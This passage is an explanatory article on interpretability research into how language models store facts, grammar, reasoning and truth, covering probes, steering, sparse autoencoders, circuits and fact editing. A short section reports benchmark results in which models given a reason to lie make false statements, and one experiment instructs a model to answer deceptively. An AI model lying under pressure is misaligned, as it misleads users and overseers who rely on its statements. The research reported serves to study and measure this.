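# Separating and Extracting Knowledge, Logic and Truth Inside Language Models

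## What extracting knowledge, logic or truth from a language model means

A large language model, the kind of neural network behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Developers train it on this single objective, over an enormous body of text, instead of teaching it grammar, geography and deduction separately. The objective rewards all three because each helps with prediction. Grammar narrows down what can follow "the keys to the cabinet", geography helps after "the capital of France is", and some ability to infer helps near the end of a proof. Training adjusts one shared set of numbers for all these purposes, and nothing in the procedure keeps them separate.

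Interpretability researchers, who study what goes on inside language models, want to separate the knowledge, logic and truth mixed together there, but they don't all mean the same thing by "extracting" them. Some want to find the numbers that store a particular fact. Others want to know whether a model reached a conclusion by reasoning or because the conclusion sounds familiar. Still others want to tell from a model's internal state whether it treats a sentence as true, regardless of what it writes.

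### How a transformer chooses the next token

Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and replaces each token with a list of numbers. It then passes these lists through a stack of layers. The number of layers and the length of the lists vary by model. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (Liu, 2026) uses two open models. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per token, and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B has 28 layers and 3,584 numbers per token.

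Each layer contains a set of attention heads and a multilayer perceptron, or MLP. Both add their results to the list at each position:

list after the layer = list before the layer + attention output + MLP output

The MLP acts second, so its input already includes the attention output. The running total is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel. The stream does no computation itself, and what one layer adds to it remains available to every later layer unless another layer cancels it by adding the opposite.

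Attention moves information between positions. In the prompt "The capital of France is", an attention head at the last position computes a query, a short list of numbers derived from the residual stream there. It compares the query with a key from each position up to and including its own, which gives each position a weight. The weights add up to 1. The head might give 0.7 to "France" and spread the rest over the other words. It then takes another list of numbers, the value, from each position, mixes the values in proportion to the weights, and adds the result to the residual stream at "is". The last position now carries information about France.

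The MLP works at one position at a time. It multiplies the list by a large table of weights, applies a simple nonlinear function (such as setting negative numbers to zero), and multiplies by another table to return to the original length. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes this as a kind of memory lookup, in which one table holds patterns to match and the other holds what to add to the stream when a pattern matches. An MLP could respond to "capital" together with "France" by adding numbers that favour "Paris". The division of labour is only a tendency. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, says that MLPs "often" retrieve facts.

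After the last layer, the model multiplies the list at the final position by one more table to get a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities. If the vocabulary held only "Paris", "Lyon" and "the", with logits of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities would be 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The model uses these probabilities to pick a token, appends it to the text and runs again.

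The entries in the tables are the model's weights. Training sets them, and they stay the same for every text the model then processes. The lists that the model computes while it processes a particular text are its activations, which differ from text to text. Whatever lets a model complete the sentence about France is in its weights even when the model is processing a recipe for soup.

Researchers often treat a list of activations as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. A direction is a fixed vector in that space, and how far the point lies along it can indicate how strongly some property is present. A feature is a direction or unit that corresponds to a recognisable concept. A circuit is a small subset of the model's components that is enough to perform a given task.

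### Form, facts, logic and truth

People who try to separate the contents of a language model are usually looking for one of four things. Linguistic form covers grammar, word choice and style. For example, "the keys is on the table" is ungrammatical even if the keys are on the table. Stored facts are associations that the model retained from training, such as the link between France and Paris. Logic concerns whether a conclusion follows from its premises, and truth concerns whether a statement matches the world.

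Logical validity is different from truth. "All fish can fly; a salmon is a fish; therefore a salmon can fly" is a valid argument because the conclusion follows from the premises, but the conclusion is false. "Some animals are mammals; dogs are animals; therefore dogs are mammals" is invalid, although its conclusion is true. A truth detector should label only the conclusion about dogs as true, while a validity detector should label only the salmon argument as valid. Stored knowledge also differs from truth, since a model can learn a popular misconception in the same way as a fact.

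Even people who read the finished text cannot always tell an error of knowledge from an error of logic. Liu sorted wrong answers to medical multiple-choice questions into errors of fact, errors in which the facts hold but the logic fails, and "overthinking", in which a model that usually gets the question right reasons its way to a wrong answer. Two clinical students labelled 500 cases independently. Their agreement was 0.61, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and they mostly disagreed about whether an error was a wrong fact or a wrong inference. This uncertainty affects any method trained on such labels or tested against them.

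### Truth, belief, correctness and honesty

Whether a statement is true depends on the world, not on the model. Correctness is a property of the model's answer. For example, "no" is the correct answer to "Is London in France?", although the statement "London is in France" is false. Belief is harder to define. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal et al., 2025) treats a model's belief as the answer it gives when nothing in the prompt pushes it to deceive, provided that its answers to related questions are consistent. Whether this counts as belief is disputed.

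Honesty compares what a model says with what it believes. In the formal version of Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, an answer is honest if it gives the value that the model itself takes to be most probable, given what it has observed. A badly informed model can always meet that standard, whereas it cannot always say what is true. Four models asked for the capital of Australia, which is Canberra, show how the notions come apart:

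| Belief | Answer | Correct? | Honest? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | Canberra | yes | yes |
| Sydney | Sydney | no | yes |
| Canberra | Sydney | no | no |
| Sydney | Canberra | yes | no |

A test that only checks answers against the facts would give full marks to the model in the last row.

Ren and colleagues measured accuracy and honesty separately. They gave 30 models prompts that create a reason to lie, such as a request for a misleading press statement, and compared the replies with the same models' answers to neutral questions. Across 27 models, those trained with more compute tended to have more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87) and to be less honest (−0.60). The models date from 2025 or earlier, and the test counts only outright false statements as dishonest. *Honesty and Its Limits* (2026) points out that dishonesty in the ordinary sense also includes misleading people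 without saying anything false.

On easy questions, the truth, the model's belief and its answer are usually the same, so researchers who use only easy questions cannot tell which of the three they have extracted.

### Decoding, isolating and eliciting

In the weakest sense, extracting a property means decoding it, so that a classifier can predict from the activations alone whether the property is present. Isolating a fact also requires being able to remove or change it while leaving everything else intact, for example by deleting the location of the Eiffel Tower without harming the model's French or its other knowledge of Paris. Eliciting a fact or property means getting the model itself to state or use it, through a prompt, further training or a change to its activations. Friedl and colleagues define the problem of eliciting latent knowledge as designing a training strategy that yields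 a capable system which honestly reports its beliefs, including those about matters its developers cannot observe.

The usual tool for decoding is the linear probe, a simple classifier trained on activations. It has one weight for each number in the activation, plus a constant called the bias. The probe multiplies each activation number by its weight and sums the products (the dot product), adds the bias, and passes the total through the sigmoid function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1:

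p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Suppose a model had only three numbers at each position, and that on reading some statement it computed the activation h = (2, −1, 0.5). Suppose also that training on labelled true and false statements had given the probe the weights w = (0.8, 0.5, −1) and the bias b = 0.4. Then:

w·h = (0.8 × 2) + (0.5 × −1) + (−1 × 0.5) = 1.6 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.6

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(0.6 + 0.4)) = 1 / (1 + e^−1) ≈ 0.73

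The probe outputs a 73 percent probability that the statement is true. A probe on Llama-3.1-8B does the same calculation with 4,096 numbers. A probe is the simplest example of a reader, which is any added device that turns activations into an answer a person can use.

Researchers often grade a probe by its AUROC, the chance that it scores a random positive example above a random negative one. Suppose a probe scores two true statements 0.9 and 0.6, and two false ones 0.7 and 0.2. The true statement scores higher in three of the four possible true-false pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC doesn't depend on the cut-off for calling a statement true, so a probe that scored every statement above 0.5 could still reach 1.

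Two further tools act on the model. Steering adds a direction to the activations during a run. Adding w to the activation above gives (2.8, −0.5, −0.5), and the probe's output rises to 0.95. Ablation removes or neutralises a part of the model, which may be a whole attention head or a single direction. Subtracting from h the part that lies along w,

h − (w·h / w·w) w ≈ (1.75, −1.16, 0.82),

leaves an activation whose dot product with w is zero. After this operation the probe returns 0.60 for every text, because only the bias remains. Both interventions are bound to change the probe's output, by arithmetic alone. Only an experiment can show whether they change the model's.

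Chain of thought is an elicitation tool in which a model writes out its reasoning before its final answer. For example, if a model is asked when a train that leaves at 14:40 and takes 85 minutes will arrive, it may write that an hour brings the time to 15:40 and another 25 minutes brings it to 16:05. Each written step becomes input for the tokens after it. Researchers call reasoning latent when it happens within the model's activations and the model writes no steps.

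### Why success at one does not bring the others

Researchers train a probe after the model is finished, and the model plays no part in that training. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, a review of the method, traces its main limitation to this separation, because a good score shows that activations correlate with a property but not whether the model uses it. The information may be left over from earlier processing and unused by later layers. The probe may also be tracking something else. According to *Beyond Decodability* (2026), a probe for grammatical category may rely mainly on word identity and still get the category right, because particular words tend to be nouns or verbs. A flexible enough probe can even memorise its training examples, so Belinkov recommends comparing results with controls such as a probe trained on random labels.

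Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested whether BERT, an early transformer that predicts words from the context on both sides, uses the information a probe finds in it. A linear probe could tell from BERT's last layer whether a word began a phrase with 85 percent accuracy, against 59 percent for always giving the more common answer. The team then removed every direction from which a linear probe could recover that property. BERT's accuracy at predicting words it could see in its input stayed at 94 percent. When they removed detailed part-of-speech information instead, accuracy fell to 12 percent.

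The two cases are hard to compare because erasing the parts of speech meant removing 585 directions, while erasing phrase beginnings meant removing only 36. Removing 585 random directions already brought accuracy down to 56 percent. The null result also has limits, because the model may have used the information in an earlier layer, and, as Barez and colleagues caution, a redundant copy may preserve the behaviour after an ablation.

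Probes for truth show a similar gap. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a truth probe on Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google, and split the activations the probe reads into features. They then told the model to answer factual questions deceptively. Removing 16 features that weighed heavily in the probe, and to which the model's answer was also sensitive, flipped 13 percent of its True/False answers. Removing 16 that weighed heavily only in the probe flipped 6 percent, and removing 16 random features flipped 1 percent. Nearly all the flips from the first group went from True to False, regardless of which answer was correct, so removing those features gave some control over the answer without making the model more truthful.

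The direction that predicts best can therefore be a poor one for steering the model. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) reports an experiment on Llama-3.1-8B with conflicting instructions, in which the direction that best separated the cases scored 0.156 when added to the activations, while an average of several probes scored 0.530. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) offers a partial remedy, which is to confine a probe to directions that affect the model's output. This improved steering by a median of 118 percent on Gemma but only 17 percent on Llama, and it lowered the probe's median accuracy from 93.8 to 90.4 percent. Conversely, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports that in transformers that count objects in images, swapping certain middle-layer activations between images changes the answer, even though a probe recovers little about the count from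 them.

Liu's medical study covers all three meanings in one model. A probe on Llama-3.1-8B distinguished overthinking from other errors with 71.6 percent accuracy, compared with 66.7 percent for always guessing the more common class. Steering the model to correct the errors, in 29 configurations, left accuracy practically unchanged, and erasing the probe's direction lowered it by 3.6 points. Liu concludes that the signal shares its directions with the computation that answers the question, so changing one disturbs the other. Steering may also have failed partly because the signal is weak. Taking the most common of ten sampled answers was a simpler way to elicit the knowledge, and it raised accuracy on new questions by 7.4 points. However, this method does not show where in the network the ability lies.

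## How language, facts and inference combine in a single answer

To find out where an answer comes from, researchers follow a single prompt through a model's layers and change one part of the computation at a time. The simplest prompts ask for one stored fact. In "Beats Music is owned by", the subject is Beats Music, the relation is ownership, and the model has to supply the attribute, "Apple".

### Recalling one fact

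In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) traced such prompts through two early open models, GPT-2 (1.5 billion weights, 48 layers) and GPT-J (6 billion weights, 28 layers). For each model, they used about 1,200 prompts that it completed correctly, and they found that recall usually takes three steps.

The early layers first gather information about the subject at the position of its last token. The team checked what an activation in a middle layer contained by multiplying it by the table that normally produces the logits after the last layer, then listing the 50 highest-scoring tokens. For "Iron Man", GPT-2's list at layer 40 included "Marvel", "Avenger", "armor" and "Stark". In the upper layers, nearly half of the listed tokens also appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. Most of this information comes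 from the MLPs. When the team zeroed the output of GPT-2's early MLPs at this position, the share of subject-related tokens fell by about 88 percent, compared with less than 30 percent when they zeroed attention.

Next, information about the relation reaches the last position in the prompt. The team found this step by blocking the last position's attention to chosen words over several consecutive layers. Blocking the words outside the subject cut the probability of the right answer by 35 to 45 percent, and blocking the subject cut it by up to 60 percent. Blocking the subject mattered in later layers than blocking the other words, so the last position already holds the relation when information about the subject arrives.

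Attention heads in the upper layers then extract the attribute that fits. For 68 percent of GPT-2's prompts, the top-scoring token in the output of at least one attention layer was the model's final answer, compared with 31 percent for the MLPs. The answer ranked about 1,000th on average in the subject's own activation, so the heads did more than pass on the most prominent token. In 30 percent of these extractions in GPT-2, and 39 percent in GPT-J, the weights of a single head already linked the subject to the attribute. Both the attention weights and the MLPs therefore store facts.

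The account leaves out nearly a third of GPT-2's prompts, and it covers only correct answers. Geva and colleagues also caution that reading a middle layer through the output table is approximate and least accurate in the early layers.

Later models do not all follow the same pattern. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho and colleagues, 2025) repeats the tracing on 17 models and gives detailed results for four small ones. GPT-2 XL and Llama-3.2-1B relied on early MLPs, as expected. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B and a DeepSeek model built on it, early attention layers contributed more. In one test, however, corrupting the output of those attention layers made little difference. The team concluded that this test did not fully suppress attention, and relied instead on a harsher one that set the output to zero. Anyone editing a stored fact would therefore first have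 to find which components hold it in that model.

### Chaining two facts

Some questions require a fact that neither the prompt nor the answer mentions. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model Anthropic released in October 2024, completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The model correctly answers "Austin". It could have memorised a similar sentence, or worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas.

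Lindsey and colleagues trained a substitute for the MLPs that imitates their output with 30 million features, only a few of which are active at once. They traced these features rather than neurons, the individual numbers that an MLP computes between its two tables, because a single neuron often responds to several apparently unrelated things. They labelled features by looking at the texts that activate them. For each prompt, they then drew an attribution graph, which shows how much each active feature raises or lowers other features and the output token's score.

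In the graph for the Dallas prompt, the features for Dallas activate features for Texas. The word "capital" activates a separate group of features that makes the model more likely to name a capital city. Together, the two groups activate features that make "Austin" more likely. The graph also contains a shortcut alongside these steps, so the answer comes partly from inference and partly from a memorised association.

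The graph describes the substitute, so the team tested it by changing the activations of the real model. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected the features for naming a capital, and the model named the capitals of other states. When the team suppressed the features for naming a capital, the model completed the sentence with something other than a capital. They then took the California features from the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated the California features, the model answered "Sacramento". Replacing Texas with something that is not a US state sometimes worked too, but the new features had to be activated more strongly.

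This is latent reasoning with a readable middle step, which researchers can change without disturbing the rest of the question. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found a similar circuit in the open model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, where small sets of ordinary neurons map a city to its state. Steering these neurons changes the answer.

In arithmetic, a single feature inside a model can both store a fact and carry out a step of a calculation. To add 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku estimates the total along one path and works out the last digit along another. The last digit comes from a feature that acts like an entry in a memorised addition table and responds when a number ending in 6 is added to one ending in 9. Lindsey and colleagues found the same feature active in tables of astronomical measurements and in academic citations, where the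 year can be calculated from the journal's volume number. When they replaced it in a citation with the feature for 9 plus 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. A method that sorts components into "knowledge" and "logic" therefore cannot classify this feature correctly.

### Which parts depend on the language

Lindsey and colleagues also asked the model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. The circuits were largely the same. Of the 27 features in the groups the team called multilingual, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 mattered enough to appear in all three simplified graphs.

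The team could change three parts of the computation separately:

| Part | Change to the activations | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Operation | Replace "antonym" features with "synonym" features | A synonym of "small" in the language of the prompt |
| Word | Replace the size features of "small" with the temperature features of "hot" | The opposite of "hot" in the language of the prompt |
| Language | Replace the features that track the language | The same answer in the new language |

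The synonym and "hot" features came from English prompts but also worked in French and Chinese. The team also measured how many features were active on both a paragraph and its translation. The overlap was greatest in the middle layers, while the first and last layers used mostly language-specific features. The shared features still affect English output words more directly than words in other languages.

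Of all the examples in the study, this comes closest to separating linguistic form from content. However, the answer changed only once the synonym features reached about four times their strength on an ordinary synonym prompt, and the published result used six times that strength. One important link, from "antonym" to "large", also seems to work by changing which words the attention heads attend to, which the method cannot explain because it takes the original model's attention weights as given.

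### Why a model answers when it does not know

A model trained only to predict text will complete almost any sentence. When Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the bare text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", it continued with "Pickleball". When they asked it, as a chat assistant, which sport Batkin plays, it replied that it could find no record of a sports figure with that name.

The difference comes from a group of "can't answer" features, which any question in the chat format activates by default. Features for unfamiliar names strengthen them. A question about Michael Jordan activates features for known people and known answers, which suppress the "can't answer" features, so the model outputs "Basketball". To confirm this, the team turned on the known-answer features during the question about Batkin. The model then output an apparently random sport, in some cases chess.

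The same mechanism can cause errors. When asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model gave the title of a famous paper that he did not write. Some of the known-answer features were active, though less so than for Michael Jordan. When the team suppressed them strongly enough, the model declined to answer. Karpathy's name was apparently familiar enough to switch off this default refusal, even though the model could not recall any of his papers. Once it had begun to answer, it produced a plausible title.

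The explanation is incomplete. Turning on the unfamiliar-name features did not make the model decline the question about Michael Jordan, and many of the changes worked only at strengths far above those in normal use. Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They published successful cases, grouped the features by hand, and captured only a small fraction of the mechanisms even in those cases. They describe the cases as existence proofs, so the Dallas example shows that a model can chain two facts internally, but not how often models do so.

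### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

Lindsey and colleagues needed a substitute model because of polysemanticity, in which one neuron responds to several unrelated concepts. The usual explanation is superposition, the theory that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over several neurons that it also uses for other concepts.

Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* gives an example in which two neurons represent five concepts, including "dog", "apple" and "heart". Suppose that the five concepts are directions on a flat plane, spaced evenly at 72 degrees, with "apple" between "dog" and "heart". The dot product of an activation with each direction measures how strongly that concept is present:

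| Active concepts | Dog | Apple | Heart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 1.00 | 0.31 | −0.81 |
| Dog and heart | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.19 |

When only "dog" is active, "dog" scores highest, and a model can ignore the weak false signal for "apple". But when "dog" and "heart" are both active, "apple" scores highest even though it is inactive, an error called interference. The scheme works well as long as few concepts are active at once, which is plausible in language because most texts are unrelated to most topics.

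Sparse autoencoders, or SAEs, are a tool for unmixing the concepts. An SAE is a small network that takes in a list of activations x and converts it into a much longer list of features f:

f = g(W(x − b₁) + b₂)

Here W is a table of weights, b₁ and b₂ are lists of constants, and g is a function that sets negative numbers to zero. A second table turns f back into an approximation of x. The SAE is trained to reproduce x accurately while keeping most of the features at zero. Arora and colleagues used SAEs with eight times as many features as the activation has numbers, so for Llama-3.1-8B, 4,096 numbers become 32,768 features. The substitute model for Claude 3.5 Haiku uses a related method that reproduces what the MLPs do to the activations instead of the activations themselves.

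Anthropic first applied SAEs to a one-layer model and later to Claude 3 Sonnet, one of its commercial models. The results depend on the researcher's choices, such as the number of features. Anthropic's *decomposing language models into understandable components* describes this number as a "knob" for resolution, since few features give a coarse picture of the model and many give a fine one. An SAE therefore does not reveal one definite list of the model's concepts.

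SAEs also lose information. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that passing a model's activations through one of the best SAEs of the time made its predictions as poor as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. SAEs are also usually not the best way to find a concept the researcher has already chosen. Arora and colleagues, citing 2025 work by Kantamneni and colleagues and by Wu and colleagues, write that supervised methods, including linear probes, often outperform them. A probe is trained on labels for the chosen concept, while an SAE is trained without them. SAEs are more useful when researchers don't know which concepts to look for.

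Anthropic's interpretability team has since turned away from decomposing whole models. Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that the team now prioritizes research that could help with safety within about 18 months. One reason is that newer models solve more problems without writing out their reasoning.

### The dispute over neurons

If neurons already had clear meanings, researchers would not need SAEs to unmix them. In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that most neurons do have clear meanings. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped produce some of the original evidence for superposition, which came from the image-recognition model InceptionV1. One of its neurons responded to both cars and cats. Cammarata now attributes this to a V shape found in both, according to an MIT Technology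 Review article summarised in *Media Monitor* (2026).

In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata splits each neuron into two halves, its positive and negative activations, and examines them separately. About 90 percent of these halves have one main job, another 7 percent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent remain unexplained. Cammarata thinks most apparent mixtures of jobs arise when a neuron's original job broadens during training. For example, one neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

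The 90 percent figure is hard to interpret because another researcher might count "iy" and "do it yourself" in that example as two concepts. Cammarata says the figure depends on such decisions and on whether weak activations count. *Media Monitor* reports that, in the same article, Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01 percent of a leading model's workings.

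In November, Goodfire published more systematic evidence in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a study of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only some of its MLPs. Setting the weakest 92.2 percent of neuron activations in those MLPs to zero raised prediction error by only 2.9 percent. A short written description of a neuron was also enough to tell passages that activate it from random text with 95 percent accuracy. The team accepts that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

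A small share of a large model can still be many neurons. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) applied the same limit of 2.9 percent to 23 open models. From the smallest to the largest model in Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9 to 21.5 percent, but their number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Individual tasks may need far fewer. Arora and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B could choose between verb forms such as "is" and "are" almost as well as usual with all but about 200 neurons fixed at their average values. Circuits made of SAE features were no smaller. This supports the case for neurons, but choosing between two forms of a verb is a very narrow task.

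Both sides may be partly right, because they often look at different parts of the model. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the residual stream but not in the neurons. Every layer writes to the same stream, so space is much scarcer there. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, point out that even if we had a perfect list of features, those features would have to pass information through the crowded stream. The weights would therefore appear to connect unrelated features. This makes it hard to read a model's rules directly from its weights, even if its neurons are clear.

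Linear probes and steering usually work on activations in the residual stream, so crowding there matters for both. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single steering direction that makes a model do four different tasks, depending on how strongly it is applied. Hewitt also found pairs of directions that each steer towards one task but steer towards an unrelated one when added together. So a direction that works well for one concept at one strength may do something else at another strength.

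*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from Anthropic's fellowship programme, comes closest to testing whether clear neurons would make facts separable. Shone and Dunlap looked at what neurons add to the residual stream as well as what activates them. They found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1 percent of sampled cases. A neuron could still serve different purposes in different texts. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, for example, one neuron adds "John" both when the text is about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and when it is about the Gospel writer John.

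That neuron has a clear meaning but is not specific to one fact, so removing it could affect what the model says about both the program and the Gospel. Shone and Dunlap found that they usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, and that most of those neurons represented related concepts. Their results suggest that people can interpret the parts a model uses to assemble a fact, even when they cannot remove the fact by deleting one part. In a second study by Shone and Dunlap, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), selected neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did, but were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

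## Separating grammar, stored facts and reasoning in the weights

Grammar, facts and reasoning may not be separate in a model even if most of its neurons have clear meanings, because different skills could use the same neurons in different combinations. The best-known reason to expect separation comes from research on the human brain.

*Dissociating Language and Thought in Large Language Models* (Mahowald, Blank and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes formal competence, knowing the rules and patterns of a language, from functional competence, using language in the world. Writing "are" in "The dogs in my bedroom are asleep" takes formal competence, because the verb has to match "dogs" and not the nearer word "bedroom". Functional competence includes reasoning, knowledge of the world, keeping track of a situation and understanding other people.

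In humans, language and reasoning seem to depend on different parts of the brain. A network of areas, usually in the left hemisphere, responds when people listen, read or form sentences, but not when they do arithmetic, reason logically or read computer code. Some people with severe aphasia have lost almost all their language but can still play chess and solve arithmetic problems. Mahowald and colleagues suggest that a model that uses language as humans do may need a similar specialisation, which developers could build in or training could produce.

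Earlier language models had nearly mastered English grammar but reasoned unevenly. Later models reason much better, but that improvement does not show whether they use separate mechanisms for grammar and reasoning.

### Comparing the circuits for different tasks

Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, looked for this separation in five open models with 2 to 8 billion weights: Llama-3 8B, Gemma-2 2B, Qwen-2 7B, Mistral-v0.3 7B and OLMo 7B. They used five formal and five functional tasks:

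| Formal task | Functional task |
|---|---|
| Verb agreement: "The keys on the cabinet" → "are" | Capitals: "France, whose capital," → "Paris" |
| Pronouns: "The heroine went home because" → "she" | Dates: a war that began in 1842 ended in 18__ → 43 or later |
| Choosing between "never" and "ever" | Working out who received an object |
| Word categories: "Roses are a type of" → "flower" | Remembering which object is in which box |
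| Plurals of invented words: one "trult", two → "trults" | Remembering the colour of each object on a table |

For each task and model, they searched for a circuit. They treated the model as a network whose edges carry the output of one attention head or MLP to a later one. To test a circuit, they ran a prompt such as "The keys on the cabinet", but replaced the activations on every edge outside the circuit with those from "The key on the cabinet", which needs a different verb. They then calculated the circuit's faithfulness:

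F = (circuit's score − corrupted score) / (full model's score − corrupted score)

For verb agreement, the score is the probability of plural verbs minus the probability of singular ones. If the full model scores 0.8 on the original prompt and −0.7 on the corrupted one, and the circuit scores 0.6, the circuit's faithfulness is (0.6 + 0.7) / (0.8 + 0.7), or 0.87. Hanna and colleagues ranked the edges by their estimated effect on the score and added them until faithfulness reached at least 0.85. On average, this took 0.71 percent of a model's edges for verb agreement and 3 percent for coloured objects.

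A circuit must be able to do the task when everything outside it is corrupted, which is a stricter test than ablation alone. In 2024, AlKhamissi and colleagues identified "language" neurons by comparing activations on sentences with activations on lists of non-words, and found that setting those neurons to zero harmed the model. Hanna and colleagues object that some neurons have activations up to 20 times larger than others in the same layer. Comparing activations is likely to pick out these neurons, and disturbing them damages a model's performance in general.

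The team first measured how much the circuits overlap by dividing the number of edges two circuits share by the number that appear in either. For example, two circuits of 100 edges that share 20 have an overlap of 20/180, or 0.11. The median overlap was 0.11 across all pairs of tasks, 0.15 for two formal tasks, 0.11 for two functional tasks and 0.11 for one of each. If the formal tasks all relied on a single language region, their circuits would have overlapped much more.

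Some related tasks shared more. Naming a country's capital and naming the country for a given capital had an overlap of 0.43. The three tasks that involve keeping track of people or objects averaged 0.27. Bare sums such as "25 + 3 =" and the copying of random tokens still had an average overlap of 0.09 with the formal tasks, so the use of English in the reasoning tasks does not fully explain their overlap with grammar.

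Every circuit included every MLP, and most of the edges common to all circuits connected MLPs to each other, throughout the model. Leaving out this "backbone" at least halved the circuits' size, but lowered the median overlap only to 0.10.

The second measure was how well one task's circuit performs another task. Median faithfulness was 0.11 between formal tasks and 0.14 between functional tasks, compared with 0.01 and 0.05 when the circuit came from one group and the task from the other. When the team grouped tasks by which circuits could perform them, the five formal tasks formed their own cluster. The division became clearer when the team built circuits from whole components or single neurons instead of edges.

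The measures disagree because overlap counts every edge equally, however much it contributes. Suppose two grammar circuits share only a fifth of their edges, but those edges account for most of each circuit's performance. Their overlap would be low, yet each could partly do the other's task. Hanna and colleagues therefore consider performance across tasks a valid measure of similarity. However, a circuit can also score well on another task because it happens to leave out components that make the right answer less likely.

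In these results, mechanisms for grammar resemble one another more than they resemble mechanisms for reasoning, but a typical grammar circuit recovers only about a tenth of the model's performance on another grammar task. They suggest that a model has no separate region that could be removed to delete its reasoning and keep its grammar, and that every MLP matters to both.

### Whether a single fact has a location

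The circuit for capitals covers hundreds of prompts, so it shows how a model recalls capitals in general but not where it stores the capital of France. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), Meng and colleagues looked for individual facts with a method called causal tracing. For example, they ran a prompt about the Eiffel Tower, then ran it again with random noise added to the numbers for "Eiffel Tower", so that the model no longer answered "Paris". During the noisy run, they restored one activation at a time to its original value. If this brought "Paris" back, information about the answer had passed through that point. Among the MLP activations, those in the middle layers at the last token of the subject had the strongest effects.

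Their editing method, ROME, treats an MLP as a memory lookup. It makes a small change to the MLP's second table so that the pattern for "Eiffel Tower" returns numbers that lead to "Rome", while changing the output for other patterns as little as possible. Its success seemed to confirm that causal tracing had found where the fact was stored.

Hase and colleagues tested that inference in 2023, in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*. They found that the strength of a layer's tracing effect was almost no help in predicting how well an edit to that layer would work. Researchers could change a fact by editing layers other than the ones tracing identified. This is possible because all later layers read from the same residual stream, so an edit in one layer can add enough evidence for "Rome" to outweigh what another layer adds for "Paris". A successful edit therefore shows that a layer can control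 the answer, but it doesn't show that the layer held the original fact.

Choe and colleagues found differences between models, and Shone and Dunlap had to change many neurons to disturb a single fact. These results also give little reason to expect each fact to be stored in one place. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) likewise conclude that memorised material is hard to pinpoint and probably spread widely through a model. They instead sort the weights by how many different texts depend on them, a method developed at Goodfire.

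### How curvature separates shared weights from memorised ones

Training reduces a model's loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text. The loss has high curvature along a combination of weights if a small change to that combination makes the loss rise steeply, and low curvature if the loss hardly changes. The model depends on the combinations with high curvature.

For a single memorised passage, the curvature is high, because a slight change to the right weights can stop the model from reciting it. Averaging over many texts reverses the pattern. Suppose that one combination of weights carries out a grammatical rule that a thousand texts all use, while another serves to recite a passage that appears in only one of them:

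| Combination of weights | Curvature for a text that uses it | Texts that use it | Average curvature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared rule | 1 | 1,000 of 1,000 | 1 |
| Memorised passage | 100 | 1 of 1,000 | 0.1 |

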